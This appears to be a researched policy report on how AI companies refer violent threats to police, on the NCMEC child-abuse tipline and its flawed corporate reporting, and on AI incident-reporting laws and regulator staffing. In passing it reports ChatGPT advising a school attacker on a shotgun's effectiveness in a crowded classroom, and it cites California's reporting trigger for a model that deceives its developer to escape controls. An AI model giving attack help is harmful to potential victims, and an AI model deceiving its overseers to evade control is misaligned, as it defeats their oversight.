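The Florida user was charged and the San Francisco user was not, but that doesn't make the first referral a success and the second a false alarm. Both users claimed to have a gun and named a target. The Florida charge is for making a written threat, so it doesn't show that the woman would have attacked anyone, and the man in San Francisco could still have been dangerous. Whether someone is charged also depends on local law and prosecutors' choices.

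The San Francisco case is also weak evidence of how Anthropic treats threats in general, because the company and its staff were the alleged targets. Most employers would call the police about such a threat, whether it came through a chatbot or by mail. Even so, more than three days passed between the message and the call, and an attacker could easily have acted in that time. Anthropic may have spent some of it reviewing the chat, or nobody may have read the chat until after the weekend.

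Anthropic hasn't published its threshold or its response times. Brinsa complains that its policies describe what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that don't meet that standard. If Brinsa is right about Anthropic, OpenAI discloses more, because it has published its stages, its general threshold and one quarterly total. In a November 2026 paper published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined how Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publicly describe their handling of violent content.

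### What the law requires

OpenAI broke no Canadian law by staying silent about the Tumbler Ridge account, according to Van Dort, and would have broken no US law either. The main rules differ in whether a company must tell the police or merely may:

| Law | Must the company tell the police? | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Yes, promptly | It suspects a crime threatening somebody's life or safety |
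| US Stored Communications Act | No, but it may | It believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay |
| Canada's current privacy law | No, but it may | Emergencies |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (pending) | No, but it must disclose any criteria it uses and how often it notified police | Regular safety plans |

Article 18 covers past, current and likely future crimes. It requires only a suspicion, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". The company must then pass on all the relevant information it has. The duty applies to hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a duty on large online platforms. Whether it applies to a private chat with an AI is less clear, as with the Act's rules on notices. A saved chat history arguably counts as hosted information, but a chatbot does much more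 than store text.

If Article 18 does apply, a company following OpenAI's threshold might break it. If reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a user will attack somebody, they could reasonably call this a suspicion but not a credible and imminent risk. Under the US statute they could then choose whether to report the user, but under the EU one they might have to.

Canada's Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would require chatbot operators to submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to describe the operator's criteria, "if any", for notifying police of a risk of death or serious injury to others. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each. Operators would have to publish the plan, but without those circumstances or any other information about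 a notification that could prejudice an investigation.

A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying it had none. But the Commission would know which companies those were, how many people each company assigns to compliance, and how it triages users' reports. That is more than any outsider currently knows about Anthropic or OpenAI. The plan would still not include the results of each referral, so the Commission could count notifications but not tell how many were justified.

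The bill could also become stricter without another vote in Parliament, because it would let regulations add measures for cases in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody. Those measures could conceivably include notifying police. Geist brought up how many issues the bill leaves to regulation when he appeared before a parliamentary committee on 1 December (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). As of 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

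Courts may create a duty before legislators do. By Sharma's count, British Columbia's case was the 38th against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge in the same California federal court. It relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision that made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people their patients threaten. No court has yet extended this duty to an AI company. The province also argues that OpenAI publicly promised to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If that argument succeeds, a company could become liable partly because it promised to look for threats, which would give other companies a reason to promise less.

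Van Dort proposes a compulsory tipline modelled on the US system for child-abuse reports. Companies would send it the serious threats that their software flags, and experts would help decide which to forward to the police. This would take the decision away from companies that fear bad publicity. But if companies sent every automated flag, most reports would be about harmless users, and the tipline would have to do the reviewing that companies now pay for. It would make more sense to require a report only after a person at the company has read the conversation.

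### How low should the threshold be?

A referral is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its costs. Suppose an attack would kill one person, which we value at $10 million, and police prevent 30% of the attacks they are warned about. Each referral costs $2,000 in police wages and does an average of $8,000 of harm to the person investigated. The company should then refer anyone with more than a 1 in 300 chance of attacking, since 10,000/(0.3 × 10,000,000) = 1/300.

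A referral threshold based on police wages is too low if police are short of staff, because wages understate the value of their time. Suppose the same hours would otherwise have prevented $52,000 of harm from other crimes. The total cost is then $60,000, and the threshold rises to a 1 in 50 chance of violence. An unreviewed flag would usually fall below that, because few flagged users are planning violence. But a case could be well above it and still not look like a credible and imminent risk to a cautious reviewer. On these invented but not absurd numbers, OpenAI was right to relax its criteria and could probably go further.

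The harm to innocent people deserves more weight than it gets in a single average. Van Dort notes that police can startle the person they visit, and that this can escalate into serious harm. A referral can also leave somebody with a police record for a joke. In *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Grenada Chronicle, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez says AI models can't reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. His examples are a novelist exploring a murder plot and a graduate student studying dangerous pathogens.

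Reading more of a user's history would help reviewers distinguish a novelist from someone planning a murder, but it would also invade the user's privacy more. A company can limit this by letting staff read further only after a first reviewer has found something serious. This protects most users, but staff may still read the drafts and private messages of a novelist whose fiction looked like a serious threat.

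The same article quotes Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, who thinks that forcing companies to build surveillance systems is "probably a bridge too far". She objects to compulsory scanning, not to reporting a threat that somebody has already found. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because if the law requires companies to report only the threats they know about, the easiest way to comply is to stop looking for threats.

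### Will people stop confiding?

A lower threshold could also fail by discouraging dangerous people from mentioning their plans to a chatbot. Suppose that under a high threshold, 60 people who are planning attacks mention them to a chatbot. The company refers 20% of them to the police, who stop a third of those referred, preventing four attacks. Under a lower threshold, the company refers 50%, which would prevent ten attacks if all 60 still mentioned their plans, but only four if 24 did. In this example, the lower threshold prevents more attacks as long as it deters fewer than 60% of the people who would have talked.

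That changes if talking to the chatbot dissuades some planners, say one in ten of those whom the company doesn't refer to police. The strict threshold then prevents 8.8 attacks in total, and the looser one prevents fewer if it deters more than about a third of the planners who would otherwise have talked to the chatbot.

Some evidence on this comes from therapists. After *Tarasoff*, many US states adopted laws on when a therapist must or may warn others about a dangerous patient. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) compared states that adopted different versions of these laws at different times and found that laws making a warning mandatory increased homicides by about 5%. Patients with violent thoughts may have hidden them or avoided treatment, and therapists may have become less willing to treat such patients because of the new legal risk.

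This is a surprisingly large effect. If people who might see a therapist commit 10% of all homicides, a 5% rise in the total means their killings rose by half. That may have happened, but states that adopted mandatory laws may also have differed in other ways that affected their murder rates. One such study is a reason to worry about silencing people, but it isn't enough to predict the size of the effect for chatbots.

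The comparison is strongest for people who use a chatbot as the Florida woman says she did. If they learn that a diary entry can bring deputies to their door, some will stop writing, including many who would never have hurt anyone. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, predicts this kind of self-censorship in Canada. The clause it cites requires a chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, leaving the user to decide whether to make contact, though the piece suggests that chatbots would themselves refer conversations to such services, possibly including the police.

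Like a reluctant therapist, a company that fears being sued over a missed threat can train its chatbot to end any conversation about violence. Bill C-34 would similarly require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill somebody and direct him to a service where he can talk to a human. This could be better than letting the chat continue, but only if he contacts the service. If he closes the window instead, the company loses its chance to learn more and the service never hears from him.

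Chatbots differ in other ways from therapists, who are trained to treat their patients. ChatGPT reportedly told the Tumbler Ridge attacker how effective a particular shotgun would be in a crowded classroom. If the lower threshold drove such a user away, she could lose a source of advice for an attack, which would be a benefit. But she could switch to another company's chatbot or run an open-weight model at home, where the warning signs might go unseen. Deterrence also works only on people who know about the monitoring. More users will learn of it as more arrests make the news, so early referrals may catch people whom later ones would not.

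*Tarasoff* shows the limits of a referral. The psychologist told the campus police that his patient was dangerous. They detained the patient briefly but released him because he seemed rational, and about two months later he killed the woman he had talked about. Police who visit a chatbot user face the same difficulty, since most people can appear calm for half an hour. Police would be better able to judge the threat if they had the full conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and a contact at the company who could tell them within hours if the user came back under another name.

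Companies could reduce the damage to trust by telling users roughly what leads to a referral. Someone angry with his boss might keep talking if he knew that angry thoughts alone don't lead to one. But a detailed list of criteria would show people planning violence which facts to leave out. Publishing the general standard, a few anonymised examples and the number of referrals would tell most users what they need to know without helping those people much.

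## Child-abuse reports and the clearinghouse between companies and police

The tipline that Van Dort proposes for violent threats would copy one that already exists for child sexual exploitation. Companies in the United States must report such exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. NCMEC is a private nonprofit that Congress has made the national clearinghouse for these reports. It received 21.3 million in 2025, far more than police could investigate, so which cases they pursue depends heavily on how well NCMEC sorts the reports.

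### What companies have to report

A US company must report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) once it knows the material is on its service. The REPORT Act, passed in May 2024, extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, which means contacting a child online to commit a sexual offence. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to *Lost and Exploited*, the Senate testimony of Shehan (2026), an NCMEC vice president. Most of this increase probably comes from better reporting, since trafficking is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years.

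The law doesn't require companies to look for abuse, to remove it or to include useful details in their reports. A company can therefore comply by sending a report that nobody can use, and a company that never looks for abuse may have nothing to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered with the CyberTipline, but only about 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent over 75% of the total.

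OpenAI sent 126,597 child-abuse reports in the first half of 2026. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, gives a figure of about 75,000 for a year earlier. The 2026 total works out to roughly 63,000 a quarter, compared with some 200 referrals of possible violence.

This doesn't mean that child exploitation is 300 times as common on ChatGPT as planned violence, because the two are detected and reported differently. Software can recognise a copy of a known abuse image, but people have to judge threats. The law also requires companies to report apparent CSAM even when no one is in imminent danger. A company that reports to a clearinghouse doesn't have to decide which cases deserve police time. If police spent 20 hours on each report, as in the earlier example about violent threats, OpenAI's reports alone would occupy about 2,500 full-time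 investigators.

### How NCMEC sorts reports

Much of the sorting is recognising files that NCMEC has seen before. People share the same images for years, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. Companies sent 29.4 million images (13.9 million unique) and 26.3 million videos (7.3 million unique) in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The other 34.5 million files were repeats. Looking at each repeat for ten seconds would have taken about 96,000 hours, or a year's work for 48 people.

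Analysts label new files with the type of content and the child's estimated age, and note features such as violence. NCMEC's software then uses hashes, short codes computed from each file, to recognise the same file when another company reports it. This leaves analysts more time for unfamiliar images, which are more likely to show a child who is still being abused.

NCMEC also has to work out which police force should receive each report. In 2025, 77% of reports involved users outside the US, 9% involved users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. NCMEC has police partners in 170 countries and territories, which a small AI company could hardly match. NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to individual US states, where regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces handle many of them.

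NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, usually details of the user, the image and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company left out too much, or if the image has gone viral and many people have already reported it. Police can see both kinds. NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. The total is two million more than the number of reports it received, so it must have counted some twice or included older ones.

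The clearinghouse escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. It found these through companies' warnings, internal alerts and staff who read the chats and files.

In February 2026, NCMEC received images of a man abusing an infant boy. The images appeared to be new, and analysts used data embedded in them to find a possible address in Louisiana. Police there identified the child and arrested the man within five hours of receiving the referral. In another case, analysts found a boy's school from the logo on his sports uniform. Shehan chose these successes to present to Congress, so they can't tell us how often the system works. But they show that a clearinghouse can add information the company never had, as long as the company sends it the image.

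### Amazon's million reports

Amazon AI Services sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025, and police could act on none of them. The reports came from scans of images and videos that Amazon had collected from the public web to train its AI models. Software compared each file with a database of known CSAM, and Amazon removed and reported every match. Amazon told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything (*Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*, The Star's reprint of the January 2026 investigation).

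The reports named no suspect, because the files came from websites rather than customers' accounts. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also left out the file, its hash and where Amazon had found it, so analysts could not examine the image or contact the website.

When people at Amazon finally checked the files, they found that only 4,376, or 0.4%, were CSAM, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because deleting a harmless picture does almost no harm. Amazon mistakenly used the same threshold for reporting, an extreme case of defensive over-reporting. Checking each match for 30 seconds before sending it would have taken about 9,150 hours, less than a year's work for five people.

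Amazon told Bloomberg that it lacked the data for an actionable report because of how it had obtained the files. But in April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had since identified web addresses for confirmed CSAM, where available, and given them to NCMEC. It could probably have found at least some of these addresses earlier, and real abuse images may have stayed online for months after Amazon detected them.

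### One box on the form

Amazon's reports also misled the public about AI-generated abuse images. The CyberTipline form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Under NCMEC's technical instructions, companies were to tick it for files they believed AI had made, but they also ticked it for real images in training data, written requests for CSAM and known images that users had uploaded with a prompt.

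In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, and none of those involved AI-generated images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* says that the newspaper ran a correction the next day, adding that the total also included attempts to create such material, but that this was still wrong for most of the reports. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article. Bloomberg didn't find out what Amazon had been reporting until six months later.

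NCMEC eventually published a breakdown for the whole of 2025. An early version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives these approximate figures:

| What the report involved | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Other CSAM found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who made or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and a text prompt to try to make it | 30,000 |
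| Users who used AI on a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
| AI's role unclear | 133,000 |

NCMEC originally counted 1.5 million AI-linked reports for 2025. After Amazon's retraction, a later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reduced the total to "more than 400,000" and raised the number of unclear reports to over 200,000. NCMEC therefore can't tell how AI was used in about half of the remaining reports. These figures count reports, not victims or images, as EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out.

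NCMEC counts over 182,000 reports, not including Amazon's, of people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. This breakdown is less reassuring than Bloomberg's findings, which Pfefferkorn had taken as good news because they suggested that companies were reporting very little of this material.

Companies also failed to label many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000. Relying on the companies' labels alone would have exaggerated the number of AI-related reports and hidden most of the AI-generated files. Police who don't know that a file is AI-generated might search for a child who doesn't exist.

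Separate boxes for training data, generated images, prompts and chats would fix part of this. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it was early in a multi-year modernisation of its reporting system, but that the result would still depend on what companies chose to enter. In June, Senator Ossoff (2026), who had helped introduce the REPORT Act, was still asking NCMEC to define a "generative AI nexus" and to say how many such reports sent to police in his state, Georgia, were actionable.

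### Meta's tips and the New Mexico trial

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half of the total. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials described many of its tips as "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified that the company over-reported because of federal law.

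In a May letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) said that its enticement reports had surged from 2024, partly because of the REPORT Act. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors. NCMEC was supposed to treat these reports as informational, but an error in its code kept sending them to the task forces until Meta discovered the problem in January 2026. By Meta's account, the correction cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, so the same staff could spend roughly 80% longer on each remaining one. Because a clearinghouse can do the same work on behalf of every police force, a mistake there can burden all of them at once.

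Other bad reports had causes unrelated to the law. Meta sent gore unrelated to children because of a fault in how it bundled files. It also sent a wave of near-duplicates after choosing to scan more of Instagram in mid-2025. Meta says it has fixed both problems.

Police also had trouble using reports based on Meta's age-prediction software, which sometimes classifies a user who claims to be an adult as a child. The reports didn't explain this classification well enough for police to get a court's permission to request the user's records. Meta has since added an explanation and the text of the user's profile to these reports. It also includes at least 30 messages in every report based on text, in case the user mentions their real age.

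NCMEC also criticised Meta for failing to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts on 11 occasions. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to limit these warnings to the most urgent cases. Both could be right, since a stricter threshold will sometimes exclude a child in danger.

### Naming the poor reporters

NCMEC can't fine a company for bad reports or force it to remove an image. In 2025, it sent notices about exploitative content to more than 875 platforms, and Shehan says over 45% of them failed to remove everything within 12 days. Publicity is one of the few ways NCMEC can pressure companies.

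In March 2026, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC which companies it regularly had to contact about poor reporting. In reply, NCMEC criticised eight companies that together sent 81% of all reports. It also listed "poor reporters", companies that had sent more than 100 reports, at least half of them without a location for a suspect or victim. Invoke AI, for example, gave no usable location in any of its 2,838 reports.

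The table compares the problems described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) with the changes described four months later in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026):

| Company | Problem in 2025 | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | No actionable reports out of 1.1 million | People check matches first; reports include files and web addresses |
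| xAI | Over 90% of reports originally not actionable | Resubmitted past reports; adds user details and image prompts |
| Grindr | Location in 4% of reports, down from 35% in 2024 | Resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised to resubmit 54,000 more |
| TikTok | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Sends much less of it; meets NCMEC every two weeks |

NCMEC told Grassley in August that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting, and his office credits his inquiry. The timing only partly supports that claim, because xAI had already resubmitted its reports in 2025, after NCMEC visited its headquarters and then took the matter to X Corp, and Amazon had been under pressure since Bloomberg's article in January.

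Grindr's case is better evidence that naming companies works. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Grindr turned down an invitation to NCMEC's roundtable in November 2025, and that 93% of the reports Grindr called "high priority" lacked a location. After Grassley wrote to the company, it agreed to attend the 2026 roundtable. Still, the August update mostly lists new procedures and promises, so the share of 2026 reports with a usable location will be a better test.

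The improvements came from a Senate committee's demand for written answers as well as from publicity. In effect, NCMEC had enlisted a stronger partner, as Braithwaite recommends for weak regulators. It may have needed one, because it depends partly on the companies it criticises. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. NCMEC still criticised Amazon by name, but Pfefferkorn reasonably asks why neither organisation explained the figures before journalists did.

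### Which report should police open first?

Police may not be able to tell how urgent a report is, even when it includes a name and address. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) studied the CyberTipline from the viewpoints of platforms, NCMEC and police in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that officers had too many reports and couldn't tell which ones mattered most. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded a single abuse image. One might lead nowhere and the other to someone who was abusing a child, but officers couldn't know which in advance.

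Grossman and colleagues attributed this partly to companies leaving important fields blank and partly to NCMEC being slow to improve its technology. Privacy law also meant that if nobody at the company had looked at a file, NCMEC might be unable to open it and police might need a warrant.

Several things have improved since then. Companies now have to report enticement and trafficking, and these reports can point to a child in danger more directly than an old image does. Some reports include longer chats, and Meta and other companies have added port numbers, which help police pick out one device among the many that may share an internet address. Police used to have to mail hard drives of seized files to NCMEC to help identify victims, but since January 2026 they have been able to send the files electronically.

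But companies still have no general duty to include such details. In March 2026, NCMEC was asking Congress to create one by passing the STOP CSAM Act. The Washington Times reports that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open an investigation. Of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on, they judged over 80% unusable, though officers may be more likely to give feedback on bad reports.

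Better details also won't give police more time. Spending one hour on each of the 1.9 million reports that NCMEC traced to a US state in 2025 would take about 950 full-time staff, and spending 20 hours on each would take 19,000.

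## Incident reports from developers to regulators

Laws on serious incidents require developers to report failures of their own AI, whereas most CyberTipline reports concern a company's users. Regulators will probably receive far fewer incident reports than the millions of CyberTipline reports that NCMEC receives, but investigating a single one could take weeks.

### The main reporting duties

Four sets of rules matter most for large AI developers. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in courts and education. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how their developers can comply. California has SB 53, and New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

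| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | A national authority or, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Administrative fines |
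| EU, Article 55 and Code | The same harms, if they are linked to the model | The AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the Code adds limits of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or stealing a model's weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
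| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Sidhu and colleagues set out the definitions and Article 73's deadlines. The state deadlines come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill to amend the RAISE Act, restates the act's penalties. In August 2026, The Next Web reported the EU's maximum fine for model developers.

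California counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself would therefore probably not trigger a report in either state. It might in the EU, because its definition includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly.

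Penalties also depend on the company's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report to Cal OES, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the $1 million penalty. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, a far stronger threat than California's penalty.

Only two of the four duties are fully working as of December 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents* had given August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article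 73 is formally in force but probably has little to apply to until then. The text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes mainly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision, so the regulators' own lack of readiness helped to delay the reports.

The Omnibus also changes who receives some of these reports. The AI Office will supervise AI systems that are built on a general-purpose model from the same company or built into the largest platforms and search engines (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Providers of high-risk systems in this group must report serious incidents directly to the Office (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*). A company like OpenAI won't have to work out which of 27 countries to tell, but one small office will have more work.

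### Deadlines as a form of triage

Graded deadlines reduce the triage a regulator has to do, because the most urgent reports have to arrive first. They also reduce reading time. Suppose a regulator receives full reports on 100 incidents a year and needs five hours to review each one. If developers also had to send a quick first notice of every incident, and each notice took three hours to deal with, staff would spend 800 hours a year on reports. If only the 15 most urgent incidents required a first notice, they would spend 545 hours.

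Article 73 allows ten days to report a death but only two to report a disrupted power grid. This order makes sense if the deadline depends on how much harm a regulator can still prevent, since a disruption may be spreading and nobody can undo a death. But a model that has contributed to one death could contribute to another within ten days, especially if millions of people use it. The two states deal with this better because their 24-hour rule applies whenever an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell the appropriate authority, which can be the police.

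The Code of Practice adds a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign. A company outside the Code must still report "without undue delay", but the AI Office would find it harder to show that its report was late.

A deadline also depends on when the reporting period begins. In California, it begins when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, the state's term for a serious incident. In New York, it begins when the developer decides that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first. If a company has good reason to suspect an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 20 March, its report would be due in New York by 4 March. If discovery means confirmation, the report would not be due in California until 4 April. New York's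 rule gives companies less reason to investigate slowly, but it will also produce more reports that turn out to be mistaken.

EU developers have to report when they can establish a causal link between the AI and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is hard to establish for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because the harm may come from a combination of the model, the tools it used and the permissions it had.

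Under triage by deadline, the developer decides whether an event counts as an incident and, if so, which deadline applies. This is the weakness of the system, because the developer can save itself trouble by choosing the category with the longer deadline, and a regulator will rarely know enough to object.

Both states also rank reports by who sends them. Their offices must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from members of the public. This keeps a small staff from being overwhelmed by complaints, but it also lets a busy office lawfully ignore an outsider's report of an incident that the developer kept quiet about.

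### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, most rules on incident reporting are weaker than these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 countries that do not host a frontier developer. It found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of serious incident reporting, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Eight of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty at all, and two more, France and Germany, had none of their own and rely on EU law.

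Schwab and colleagues argue that an enforceable duty needs a receiver, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. Nine provisions apply to companies that provide AI, but only three of those are binding and in force, all from the EU.

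The count of 19 may make the rules look weaker than they are. A bank can take a voluntary guideline from its own supervisor seriously because it knows the supervisor will ask about it at their next meeting. As Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, such guidance can also take effect without new legislation.

Countries also reuse reporting channels built for other problems, such as cyberattacks or money laundering. This costs little because the staff and powers already exist. But the existing reporting triggers often don't cover AI harms. A bank's chatbot could give thousands of customers ruinous advice without leaking any data, causing an outage or making a suspicious payment, so nobody would have to report it. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided this gap by telling firms to file a report when their suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes.

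India and Korea try to increase reporting in different ways. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database with no threat of penalties for reporting. A separate Indian committee on AI in finance recommended "a tolerant, good-faith approach" to encourage early disclosure. Korea instead lowers the threshold for reporting. Under its guidance, financial companies should report immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur.

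India's approach reduces the risk to firms of reporting honestly, while Korea's asks them to report earlier. Neither has much force yet, because the Indian database is still a plan and the Korean guidance is voluntary, with no fixed deadline or penalty. India's approach is closer to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system. Korea's reporting trigger would catch more problems before they cause harm, but the supervisor would need far more staff to read reports about harm that never occurred. That workload may be manageable in Korea because the guidance covers only one industry and only incidents that could have systemic effects.

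The EU's Code is more cautious about near misses. It leaves the developer to assess whether a near miss seriously undermines its earlier case that the model's risks were acceptable. If the developer decides that it doesn't, the developer need not report the near miss to the AI Office.

Schwab and colleagues identify a further gap that better deadlines wouldn't close. Every duty they found asks one organisation to report on what it controls, and none requires anyone to combine reports from different developers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reporting should work as an early warning system that helps authorities identify harmful patterns. But a pattern spread across several developers' models may go unnoticed.

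### Who will read the reports?

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. Most do not investigate incidents, because the Office has six units, including one for AI and robotics research and one called "AI for Societal Good". The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, employs 30 people who work almost entirely on the risks of agents.

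The Office also has trouble hiring specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff:

| Employer | Annual base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000 |

EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still large. Slow recruitment adds to the problem. The Office also needs access to powerful computers to reproduce a failure in a frontier model, and Gardhouse and colleagues say its plan for getting that access is unclear. The UK institute, by contrast, has priority access to national supercomputers.

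Even a well-staffed office might do little with a report about a model. The Act requires the authority to take measures such as a recall after a serious incident with a high-risk system, but it leaves the response to the Commission's discretion when the incident involves a general-purpose model. In that case, the Code calls for the developer to propose what regulators should do. This makes sensible use of the developer's knowledge, but an office short of specialists will find it hard to reject a weak proposal.

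Cal OES normally handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its portal for reporting AI incidents is on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, which suggests that cybersecurity staff receive the reports first. These staff have relevant skills for investigating a stolen model, but fewer for investigating a model that deceives its developer. SB 53 appropriated no money for the work, though the state can fund it through the ordinary budget. The law requires only a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so staff will often need to request more information before they can judge a case.

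Cal OES has not yet published a count of the reports it has received. Its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised totals. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) writes that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility". If the summary shows three incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell whether serious failures are rare, the definition is too narrow, or companies are withholding reports.

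New York has tried to solve the funding problem in advance. Large developers will share the cost of administering their disclosure statements, according to *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, from Cybersecurity Law Report. Such charges could pay for a useful office at little cost to the companies. If eight developers equally split the $4 million annual cost of a team of 20, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The July 2026 bill would also make each large developer hire an outside verifier every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The state would get technical help without having to employ the experts itself, though until 2029 developers could choose their own verifiers, who wouldn't need accreditation.

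The new office has until January 2028 to publish its first summary of incidents. It will also be able to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

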